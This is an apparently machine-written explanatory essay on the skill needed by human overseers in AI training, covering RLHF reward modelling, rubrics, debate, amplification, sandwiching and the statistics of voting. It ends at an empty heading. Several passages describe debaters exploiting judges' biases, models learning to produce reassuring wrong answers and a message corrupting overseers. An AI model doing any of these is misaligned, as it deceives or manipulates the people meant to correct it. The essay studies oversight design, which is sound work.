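# How Much Skill Human Overseers of AI Training Need

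## What human overseers do when an AI is trained

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquires its abilities in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This makes it good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook on the subject, a large pretrained model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" produced George W. Bush's name and then unrelated scraps of web text. The second stage, post-training, trains the model to answer questions. In this stage, people called overseers compare the model's answers, write the criteria for grading them or decide which of two arguments is right, and their judgements are used to steer the training.

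The work has become an industry. In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for ChatGPT. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, an average of more than $130 each.

### One comparison, followed through

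Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I take warfarin, a blood thinner, and I have a bad headache. Can I take ibuprofen?" The model produces two answers, and an overseer sees them side by side and clicks on one. Answer A is warm and neatly laid out. It says yes, recommends taking the tablets with food and gives a dose. Answer B is shorter and a little stiff. It says to avoid ibuprofen because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, mentions paracetamol as the usual alternative and suggests asking a pharmacist. B is the right choice, but an overseer who has never heard of the interaction may well click on A.

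Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such clicks to change a model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as canonical the three-step recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned a pretrained model on example answers that overseers had written, using about 13,000 prompts, so that it would at least respond in the right form. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, they asked overseers to rank between four and nine of the model's outputs at a time. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairs and is much quicker than making 36 separate comparisons.

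Those comparisons train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. If two answers score r(A) and r(B), the model's predicted probability that an overseer prefers B depends only on the difference between the scores and equals σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the overseer's choice. If B scores one point higher than A, the predicted probability that the overseer prefers B is 73%. If the overseer chooses B, the loss is 0.31 and training moves the scores a little further apart. If the overseer chooses A, the loss is 1.31 and training adjusts the scores in the opposite direction, about 2.7 times as strongly. Training therefore adjusts the scores more after a surprising choice than after an expected one, and the formula doesn't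 account for whether the overseer was right.

In the last step, the main model writes new answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step. If overseers make enough mistakes like clicking on A, the reward model will score reassuring, tidy answers about drug combinations more highly, and the updated model will produce more of them in conversations that no overseer reads. Overseers can then compare the updated model's outputs to start another round. Lambert reports that commercial suppliers typically deliver comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and that buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

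If an overseer is shown two wrong answers, they can pick the less harmful one, and the model can still learn from that choice.

### Four jobs

An overseer comparing outputs may also record how strong the preference is on a five- or eight-point scale, though teams commonly reduce this to which answer won. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, compared with less than a cent for the same judgement from an AI model. AI models therefore now do much of the routine comparing. But leading companies still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and people are still needed where models are at the edge of what they can do and where someone has to establish the true answer.

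Other overseers write grading criteria, or rubrics, and may never compare two answers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens this to designing the bar exam for lawyers. A rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has 7 to 20 items, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For the warfarin question, an essential item might be a warning about bleeding, and a pitfall might be giving an ibuprofen dose. A language model checks each new answer against the rubric, and the result becomes the reward. Rubrics suit medicine because, as *ConRub-Med* (2026) explains, feedback on an open-ended medical answer has to cover accuracy, completeness, safety and suitable uncertainty, and comparing the answer with a fixed one can't do that.

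Writing rubrics uses an expert's time more efficiently than comparing answers, because one rubric grades every attempt at its question. *Health-SCORE* (2026) extends this to new questions by condensing physician-validated criteria for single questions into general principles and applying the ones that fit. Anything the physicians omit will also be missing wherever their criteria are reused. AI models can write rubrics too. *Rubrics as Rewards* had them do so from reference answers because human-written rubrics were scarce. However, *ConRub-Med* cites a benchmark in which a gap persists between expert-written and model-written criteria.

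The third job is checking long or hard-to-follow work with the help of an AI assistant that points out possible faults. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The hard part is then judging the assistant's advice. An overseer can ignore good advice out of overconfidence, or accept everything the assistant says, including its mistakes.

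The fourth is judging a debate, in which the overseer reads two AIs' arguments for different answers and picks a winner. That choice is the training signal.

Some training needs no human label because a program can check the result. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For example, if a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final figure from its answer and award 1 point for 77 and 0 for anything else. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests. This method produced the "reasoning" models that appeared from late 2024 onwards. Overseers don't mark the answers, but somebody still has to supply suitable problems and good tests. The overseer's skill matters most for tasks like the warfarin question, where some answers are better than others but no program can check which.

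### Work an overseer cannot judge unaided

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they could not judge on their own. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. UK AISI describes the common strategy as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably.

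Debate is one way of doing so. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes two AIs that argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Each is trained only to win, in the hope that honesty turns out to be the most convincing strategy. An AI defending ibuprofen would have to answer its opponent's point about bleeding, and a judge who had never heard of the interaction would now know to ask about it. But if the judge had the wrong weaknesses, training would favour whichever debater exploited them best.

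Consultancy is the comparison condition for debate. A single AI advises the judge and may defend a wrong answer, with no opponent to point that out. If judges do no better with two debaters than with one consultant, the debate has not helped them.

Amplification makes an overseer more capable by letting them split a task and hand the parts to AI assistants or other people. For the headache question, one helper might look up what warfarin does and another how ibuprofen affects bleeding, and the overseer would combine their findings. In the iterated version, developers train a model to give answers consistent with such findings, and the model can then help with harder questions.

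Sandwiching is an experiment that tests whether an oversight method works. Non-experts supervise a model using the method, and experts, who take no part in the supervision, check how well they did. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the name refers to the model's ability, which lies between the layperson's and the expert's. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by how far the result under non-expert supervision falls short of the result under expert supervision. When Bowman and colleagues ran an early version, people who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done without it. The experiment requires tasks where experts still outperform the model, which were easier to find in 2022 than they are in late 2026.

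### Four things that go by the name of skill

A company that advertises for "skilled" overseers could want domain knowledge, such as knowing that warfarin and ibuprofen should not be taken together. It could also want judging skill, which is the ability to weigh arguments and evidence, resist persuasion and know how sure to be. Irving and Askell firmly distinguish the two, and suggest that skill in evaluating arguments might carry over from one field to another even where expertise does not.

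Overseers also need to follow a procedure. Ouyang and colleagues had them put helpfulness to the user first while gathering training data, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An overseer who applied their own order of priorities both times would have spoiled at least one set of judgements, however sound those priorities were. Finally, overseers need to act in good faith, which means reading both answers before choosing and reporting what they really think. This shouldn't be taken for granted. Many of Mercor's contractors are helping to automate their own professions, which gives them less reason than most to care how the product turns out, though good pay gives them some reason to care.

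A person can have one of these without another. Irving and Askell take the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project as their model for finding good debate judges. The project identified amateurs who forecast world events more accurately than many professional forecasters, and who continued to do so for years. The professionals were informed about politics but were worse at deciding what their information implied and how confident to be.

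It can be hard to tell from a wrong verdict which of the four was missing. Irving and Askell also tried some informal debates between people on questions in theoretical computer science, with one debater assigned to lie. In one of them, a layperson who had been in the room throughout sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected. Someone who saw only the verdict might have concluded that the debate needed a cleverer judge. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions during the next debate, and that fixed the problem.

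### Error, and where to set the level

All overseers make mistakes, and it matters a great deal whether those mistakes are random or systematic. Random errors, such as accidental clicks and misreadings, fall in both directions and cancel out over many judgements. Systematic errors favour the same kind of answer each time, so more judgements do not remove them, and a model can learn to exploit them. If most overseers do not know about the bleeding risk and most like a friendly tone, ten thousand clicks will favour answer A more firmly than ten did.

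Lambert lists several such biases in human comparisons, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and answers that agree with the person judging them. Yet as a rule of thumb, he describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI judgements as the reverse. These claims are compatible if "low-bias" means less biased than AI. The rule is therefore more useful for choosing between people and AI than for choosing among people.

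Agreement between overseers is a poor guide to their skill. The overseers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a separate group who had taken no screening test agreed about 77% of the time. High agreement suggests that overseers make few random errors, but it also rises when they share a blind spot.

Whoever runs the training has to decide how much skill to require, weighing the accuracy gained against the money spent and the number of qualified people available. Replacing crowd workers (people hired online for short tasks without proof of expertise) with pharmacists would remove the error about ibuprofen. At $10 a prompt, comparisons on the scale of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would cost $330,000. With specialists at the $1,000 an hour that some contractors now earn, and assuming they got through ten prompts an hour,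 the same work would take 3,300 hours and cost $3.3 million. Buyers already have to book people for mathematics and coding weeks in advance.

Overseers need not have the same level of skill for every question. Lambert describes research that sends a set of difficult cases to people and leaves the rest to AI. A similar rule could send questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist and requests for birthday poems to a crowd worker. This would work only if someone could sort the questions beforehand, and a person who doesn't know that ibuprofen interacts with some other drugs would think a question about taking it for a headache was easy.

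## What each oversight method expects of its human

Sorting questions by difficulty requires some idea of what makes a person good at judging them, and that depends on the oversight method. Even when people only compare answers, the qualifications they need depend on what the company wants their choices to represent.

### Direct feedback

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three things a company might want from its overseers' judgements, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. Companies seldom say which one they want, although each requires a different kind of person.

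Under the extension model, overseers answer as the AI's designers would have answered in the many cases the designers have no time for, so the skill they need is imitating the designers. Designers can test for it by labelling some examples themselves and dropping anyone who disagrees with those labels too often, and they can overrule any judgement they dislike. Taken strictly, the model doesn't require expertise. If the designers preferred the friendly answer about ibuprofen, a pharmacist who rejected it would be a bad overseer. Coyne allows an exception for designers who want the answers to be correct. They should choose people who can tell whether an answer is correct, even if those people think differently from them.

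Under the evidence model, an overseer's judgement gives the designers a reason to change their minds. If the evidence concerns a fact, overseers need expertise, and the designers may exclude people who lack it. If it concerns what a community thinks, such as whether a joke is offensive, overseers need either to be unusually good at judging other people's opinions or just to belong to a representative sample.

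Under the authority model, the overseers' choices bind the designers because of who the overseers are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". The designers should choose overseers at random from the public and agree in advance to respect their decisions. Testing overseers for skill or agreement would defeat the purpose by removing people whose views differ.

Agreement between overseers is evidence of good work only if they are all trying to match the designers' judgments or the facts. If they are meant to represent a public whose members disagree, high agreement suggests that the recruiters chose too narrow a group.

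Two projects from 2022 differed on whether to select workers who agreed with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers. When choosing contractors, they applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own labels, and they answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. As Coyne recounts, they picked people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and banned a few whose work was very poor, but did not filter for agreement. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good a use of money as a smaller, more heavily checked one. Coyne classes Anthropic's approach as the evidence model, though it is a loose version, since people chosen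 for interesting conversations may lack knowledge of a given subject, such as blood thinners.

Neither team kept to one model of the overseer's role. Ouyang and colleagues also asked candidates how well they could recognise speech that different groups would find sensitive, which matters only if the candidates know something the researchers don't. Bai and colleagues discussed hard cases with their workers on Slack, so the researchers' own views could again influence the workers' judgements. Coyne also points out that Ouyang and colleagues told overseers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without telling them whether to go by company policy, public opinion or their own conscience.

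Contractors match researchers' judgments only moderately well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a model whose summaries they would like, so they judged some of the same pairs of summaries as their contractors. The contractors agreed with them about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On one part of the data, taking the majority view of three contractors raised agreement from 72% to 77%. If the contractors' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have agreed with the researchers about 81% of the time, so several contractors must have disagreed with the researchers on the same pairs. The researchers attributed much of the noise to how difficult and subjective the comparisons were, and leaving out the contractors with poorer agreement did not help. A company that measured 73% agreement therefore could not conclude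 that it had hired the wrong people.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which model a company is using. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. About half were in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. This mix is not a great problem if the contractors' job was to imitate the researchers, but they would be a very poor sample of the public. The survey found no further information about who the overseers were for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work.

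Coyne advises choosing the model according to what would make an answer right. Whether a medication dose is correct is a matter of fact and calls for people who know. Whether it is offensive to repeat a word from a pop song depends on what the community thinks. A chatbot's tone is largely for its designers to decide, but Coyne thinks the public should have a binding say on whether it takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election. An overseer who compares the two warfarin answers decides at least two such questions with one click. A pharmacist has special standing to judge the bleeding risk, but not whether the stiff tone is acceptable. Coyne therefore recommends that companies collect these judgements separately, from different people if need be. This costs more to run, but companies would pay pharmacists only for the judgements that need their expertise.

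People can also put their judgement in writing and let a model apply it. In constitutional AI, a model compares answers using principles that people have chosen. Coyne treats the choice of principles as extension, so the skill that matters is the writer's. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist needs to write a rubric about drug interactions, however capable the model that applies it. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group from outside the company chooses the principles, and its claim to do so rests on being representative.

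### Amplification

Amplification requires the overseer to break work into parts as well as judge it. It is based on a thought experiment in which a person can hand any part of a question to a copy of themselves, who can hand parts of that part to further copies, and so on. The method could achieve at most what such a hierarchy could work out. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model along these lines. People demonstrate how to do small tasks, and the model learns to do them. People then break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the model can already handle, and the combined results are used to train the model in the next round.

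OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, sets out two abilities that a person must have: identifying the smaller components of a task and doing very small instances of it. Someone defending a computer network might split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two could interact. They would also need to recognise whether a single line in a log file looked suspicious. A novice could easily leave out the interactions, and then nobody in the hierarchy would look for them. The first experiments used an algorithm in place of the human on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points, so they did not test whether people have these abilities. Separate experiments had real people split tasks.

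The skill an overseer needs in amplification depends on how much of the task they get to see. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) describes two quite different kinds of overseer found in discussions of the method. A high-bandwidth overseer receives a task in ordinary language, has between 15 minutes and a day to work on it, and can look at as much of the material as time allows. The main requirement is that they are trying to help. Saunders worries about whether tasks can be divided into pieces of that size, for example whether someone could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook by delegating to people who don't understand the material and have only 15 minutes each with the book.

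For security, a low-bandwidth overseer may respond only to inputs from a fixed, finite set. Paul Christiano, who devised the approach, worries that some message, perhaps a clever philosophical argument or blackmail, could turn a well-meaning overseer against the project. Adding more copies of the overseer would not help, because the same message would work on all of them, and one corrupted copy could pass it on. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano guesses that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably contain no such attack and that a set of 10³⁰ probably would, but he is unsure where in between attacks would start to appear. Saunders converts this range to 10 to 38 words of typical English.

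The lower figure is based on how many messages people could feasibly check. Someone who wrote a test message every 30 seconds in a 40-hour week would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that people actively looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would make it feasible to cover the equivalent of 100 million random messages. Even at 1,000 times the random rate, the same ten people would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰. The guess is also about a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom the designers have briefed on every problem they can think of, so it may not hold for a crowd worker who has had no such briefing.

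With only 10⁸ inputs, a lookup table of the overseer's responses could replace the overseer. (At Christiano's pace, one person would need 500 years to fill it in, but the argument only requires that the table could exist.) Saunders observes that anyone who doubts that a lookup table could accomplish some task, however many times the system consulted it, should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

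The restriction therefore moves the skill from the overseer to whoever designs the decomposition. An experienced doctor who read the whole warfarin message might notice that a bad headache in someone taking a blood thinner can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. Even an excellent doctor could not notice this if they saw only "Does ibuprofen interact with warfarin?", so the designer would need to have made the system ask about the headache. Christiano accepts losses of this kind. If no translator ever sees a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the system may be unable to translate French and able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. He hopes it could still learn to use dictionaries and human experts safely.

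The designer also has to avoid subtler mistakes, such as splitting a question in a way that seems natural but is dangerous. Christiano and Saunders both give the example of answering "What should I do for this user?" by asking what the user's values are and then which action best serves them. The description of those values will be imperfect, and a system that single-mindedly pursues it may stop leaving the user room to correct it. This could happen even if each overseer answered their own small question honestly. Christiano concludes that the human has to do more than "being sensible", and mainly expects this to go well if researchers first make progress on the theory. Very few people could pass a hiring test for that, but a company would need only a handful of them.

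### Debate

In debate, the two AIs do most of the work of breaking up the argument, and the human judge rules on the part they end up disputing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In one of their examples, an AI claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. The rules require it to split the total between the two halves of the range, and it claims 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Its opponent says the second figure is false, so the AI has to split that range in turn. After seven splits, it can end up defending the claim that 99 is prime. A judge who can add small numbers and divide 99 by 3 can then settle the debate without knowing how many primes there are. A debate about the number of primes up to a trillion would take about 40 splits.

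The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI proposes a solution x and the judge only has to check it, the judge can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to verify. If a second AI may then reply with an objection y, the first wins when some x survives every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems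 a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. This class includes perfect play in many board games.

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play leads to the right answer. This idealises people in several ways. A company must use the people it can hire and cannot choose a judge to fit each problem. The theorem's judge is an algorithm, so it never misreads a statement or gets tired, and it has no opinions before the debate begins. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity arguments as "analogies only" and say that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with real people.

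They also discuss demands that a human judge would face and the algorithm doesn't. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the judge may never consider the honest debater's case. A judge also has to apply an unfamiliar rule. In ordinary competitive debating, a speaker has to answer every point the opponent makes, but here it is enough to show that one of them is misleading. A judge who is persuaded by one of a speaker's points and then learns that another was misleading should rule against that speaker, but may not want to. Judges should also reward a debater who shows that nobody could know the answer, but not so readily that pleading ignorance becomes the best strategy. Most of these tasks require skill at judging. Domain knowledge matters at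 the end, when the dispute has to narrow to a step that the judge can check even if some of its terms are new to them.

In theory, the judge in a debate might have to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. In its protocol, one AI writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single step it says is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, its result and the two values that went into it. For a computation of m steps this takes about log₂(m) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps, and nearly all of them identify the step. More generally, for any question that debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which the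 paper puts at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

This is encouraging about how much of an overseer's time is needed. It is less informative about skill, because each step is a simple logical operation with a rule everyone knows, and the judge applies it perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where debaters can consult human judgement but not compute it themselves.

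Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, treat human judgement in this way. In their example, an AI defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the AI says that 66 are favourable. If most are actually unfavourable, at least 17 of those 66 must be misdescribed, so checking one at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie. If the AI says that 50 are favourable, a single false description is enough to reverse the conclusion, and a random check has only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Under their rules, a debater who relies on such a fragile argument loses. This seems sensible for human judges, who will get some of the small questions wrong.

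Deeper arguments require more human answers. Li and colleagues measure an argument's fragility with a number ρ, which is about 4 for the argument from 66 papers. If the argument has d layers, one debate catches a lie with probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, or 1 in 64 for three layers, so the debate has to run many times. An honest debater and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ human answers. Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can do fundamentally better when the only way to learn what a human would say is to ask. The figure of 20 queries therefore does not apply directly to people. The human is no longer modelled as a known algorithm, but their answer to each of the smallest questions is still correct by definition, so how wrong a judge can be before training fails has to be calculated separately.

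### The threshold model

Irving and colleagues took the theorem to mean that above some level of judging performance, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. They did not know whether people reach that level. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell developed this idea into a model in which debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. Biased judges who change their minds when someone points out the bias reach better answers than they would alone. But if judges welcome anything that flatters their bias, training will produce debaters who supply it, and the judges will reach worse answers than they would alone.

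If this is right, recruiting slightly weak judges makes the result much worse, and a company that does so might do better not to use debate at all. Gradually lowering the standard for judges to save money would also be dangerous, because debate would fail suddenly.

Irving and Askell call the model "only intuition" and give two ways it could be wrong. The region between clear success and clear failure could be so wide that many judges would fall inside it, and passing a screening test would then guarantee little. Or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. Judges would then need to be tested on each kind of question they would decide, and the approach gives no way to do this where nobody knows the true answers.

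Some remedies might raise people above the threshold. Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to better judges, and cite research in which tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who was prone to belief bias. They also suggest training, different instructions, and avoiding the kinds of question that people judge badly. The simplest remedy is a majority vote among several judges, but it can make results worse if each judge is wrong more than half the time. If 11 judges make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Experiments can test whether debate helps actual people. One example is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), whose title states the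 main finding.

### Questions on which experts disagree

Amplification and debate both rely on a person to judge a small question, and both assume that one person can judge it correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the original debate paper. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Splitting such a task may only produce smaller tasks of the same kind. For example, part of assessing whether a new AI system is safe might be deciding how much weight to give an experiment on a different model. Experts could disagree about that, and a judge who got it wrong could invalidate the whole assessment.

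Experts disagree for different reasons, and hiring better experts would resolve only some of their disagreements. If the evidence is thin, two doctors might disagree about whether a patient who has had a brain bleed should go back on warfarin. There may well be a right answer, and a more skilled judge would be more likely to find it. The doctors might also disagree because one gives more weight to avoiding a stroke and the other to avoiding a second bleed. Coyne's evidence model doesn't fit that disagreement, because no fact would settle it and someone has to have the standing to decide.

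Bowkis and colleagues answer their own objection by arguing that splitting tasks up still helps as long as people find each part easier to judge correctly than the whole. They regard it as an open question how often this holds for AI safety research. Easier parts may not be enough, though. Suppose an expert would judge a whole task correctly 60% of the time and each of five parts 90% of the time. If the conclusion depends on judging all five parts correctly and the mistakes are independent, the expert will reach the right conclusion 59% of the time, which is no improvement. If it depends on judging only a majority of the parts correctly, the expert will reach it 99% of the time. The same overseer can therefore be skilled enough for one way of splitting a task but not for another, which is a further reason to prefer the sturdier arguments that Li and colleagues' rules require.

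Even the 99% figure holds only if the mistakes are independent. If the expert's errors all had the same cause, they would occur together and the figure would fall back to 90%. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest an AI system is safe but all rely on one unproven theory of how such systems behave. Someone who treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident, even after judging each paper correctly. Overseers who put the parts back together therefore need to recognise when several findings could fail for the same reason, but existing methods give them little help.

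The table sets out what each method assumes of its human.

| Method | What the human must be able to do | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback as extension | Judge as the designers would | The model learns the overseers' preferences in place of the designers' |
| Direct feedback as evidence about facts | Know the subject | Plausible mistakes, such as recommending ibuprofen with warfarin, earn high scores |
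| Direct feedback as evidence about a community's views | Belong to a representative sample, or read other people's opinions well | The model treats one group's standards as everyone's |
| Direct feedback as authority | Belong to a random, representative sample; no skill needed | The company claims a public mandate that it does not have |
| Amplification, high bandwidth | Split a task sensibly, do small pieces of it and try to help | Nobody examines the parts left out, and one corrupted overseer can corrupt others |
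| Amplification, low bandwidth | Answer short queries reliably; the designer must know how to split tasks safely | Honest answers to small questions add up to a harmful or useless result |
| Debate | Follow an argument, set aside prior beliefs and rule correctly on the last disputed step | Training favours whichever debater best exploits the judge's weaknesses |

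## How much overseer error training can absorb

Training can absorb a lot of random error, provided the developer pays for more labels. Suppose answer B is better than answer A, and each overseer clicks on the wrong one with probability e. If a click on B counts as +1 and a click on A as −1, perfect overseers would average +1, while these overseers average (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. The signal therefore has 80% of its full strength if overseers are right 90% of the time, 40% if they are right 70% of the time, and none if they are right 50% of the time.

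A reward model that learns from such clicks still puts the answers in the right order, though random errors narrow the gap between their scores. If 90% of clicks favour B, the model learns to score B about 2.2 points above A. If 70% do, the gap is about 0.85 points, because σ(0.85) is 0.70.

More labels make up for the weaker signal. The chance variation in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the signal is only 1 − 2e times as strong, so the variation has to shrink by the same factor. This takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 90% accuracy, 6.25 times at 70%, 25 times at 60% and 100 times at 55%.

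Workers who are right 70% of the time must supply four times as many labels as experts who are right 90% of the time, so experts are cheaper if they charge less than four times as much per label. The specialists in the earlier cost example charged ten times as much as ordinary overseers ($100 a prompt against $10). If they were right 90% of the time, they would be worth the price only if the ordinary overseers were right less than about 63% of the time. Paying for even better experts saves little more, since going from 90% to 99% accuracy reduces the number of labels needed by only a third.

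The factor of four applies when each label adds a little evidence about a general pattern and the developer can spread the labels over many questions. It is too low when the developer needs the right answer to one particular question, for example to write an answer key. It takes a majority vote of nine workers who are each right 70% of the time to match one expert who is right 90% of the time, assuming the workers make their mistakes independently.

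### Voting

A majority vote of five judges is right when at least three of them are. If each judge is right 70% of the time and they err independently, exactly three are right 31% of the time, exactly four 36% and all five 17%, so the vote is right 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the vote is right 41% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, generalises this. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of equally accurate judges who vote independently between two answers. If each judge is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the panel grows. If each is right less than half the time, that probability falls.

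Real judges differ in accuracy, which can make their majority vote more accurate than if they were all equally good. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding that identifies the best possible panel for a given average accuracy. For three judges who average 70%, the best panel has two who are always right and one who is right 10% of the time. This panel is always right because the two good judges outvote the third, whereas three judges at 70% each would reach 78%. Nobody can hire infallible judges, but two at 90% and one at 30% would still reach 86%. A company with a fixed training budget might therefore do better to train most of a panel to be excellent than to train all of it to be fairly good.

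Voting multiplies the cost of every label, so some developers try to avoid unnecessary votes. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes an image-labelling system that predicts whether a worker will disagree with the eventual majority and uses this to decide whether to cancel the assignment. In simulations it removed 35% of the repeat labels and almost always reached the same result. However, the researchers judged success against the majority's verdict, so any mistake that most workers shared counted as correct.

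Shared mistakes are the main limit on how much voting can reduce error. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. A panel of n judges is worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, 25 judges are worth about four independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth no more than five.

A correlation of 0.2 between human overseers' errors may be realistic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a majority vote among three contractors helped only about half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Under the beta-binomial model, a standard model in which some items are harder than others for everyone, this implies a correlation slightly below 0.2.

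AI judges seem to be more alike. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if they had erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

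*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found much the same when it tested 16 small models at deciding whether solutions matched a reference answer. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-model juries drawn from the top five models was right 89.61% of the time. The improvement of 0.06 percentage points is within the margin of error, and a jury takes three times the work. If their errors had been independent, the same three models would have reached about 97%.

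A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Someone who already knows which judge is best would probably do better to use that judge alone.

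A panel can be useful even when its judges' errors are correlated. The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked labels for online shopping, had 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every one of them. Errors were more strongly correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt for an existing one. *JABER* (2026) reports that AI judges that share evaluation criteria also tend to share errors. If the same is true of people, a company that wants informative votes should recruit overseers from different backgrounds and expect a common rulebook to make their mistakes more similar as well as less frequent.

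### Estimating who is reliable

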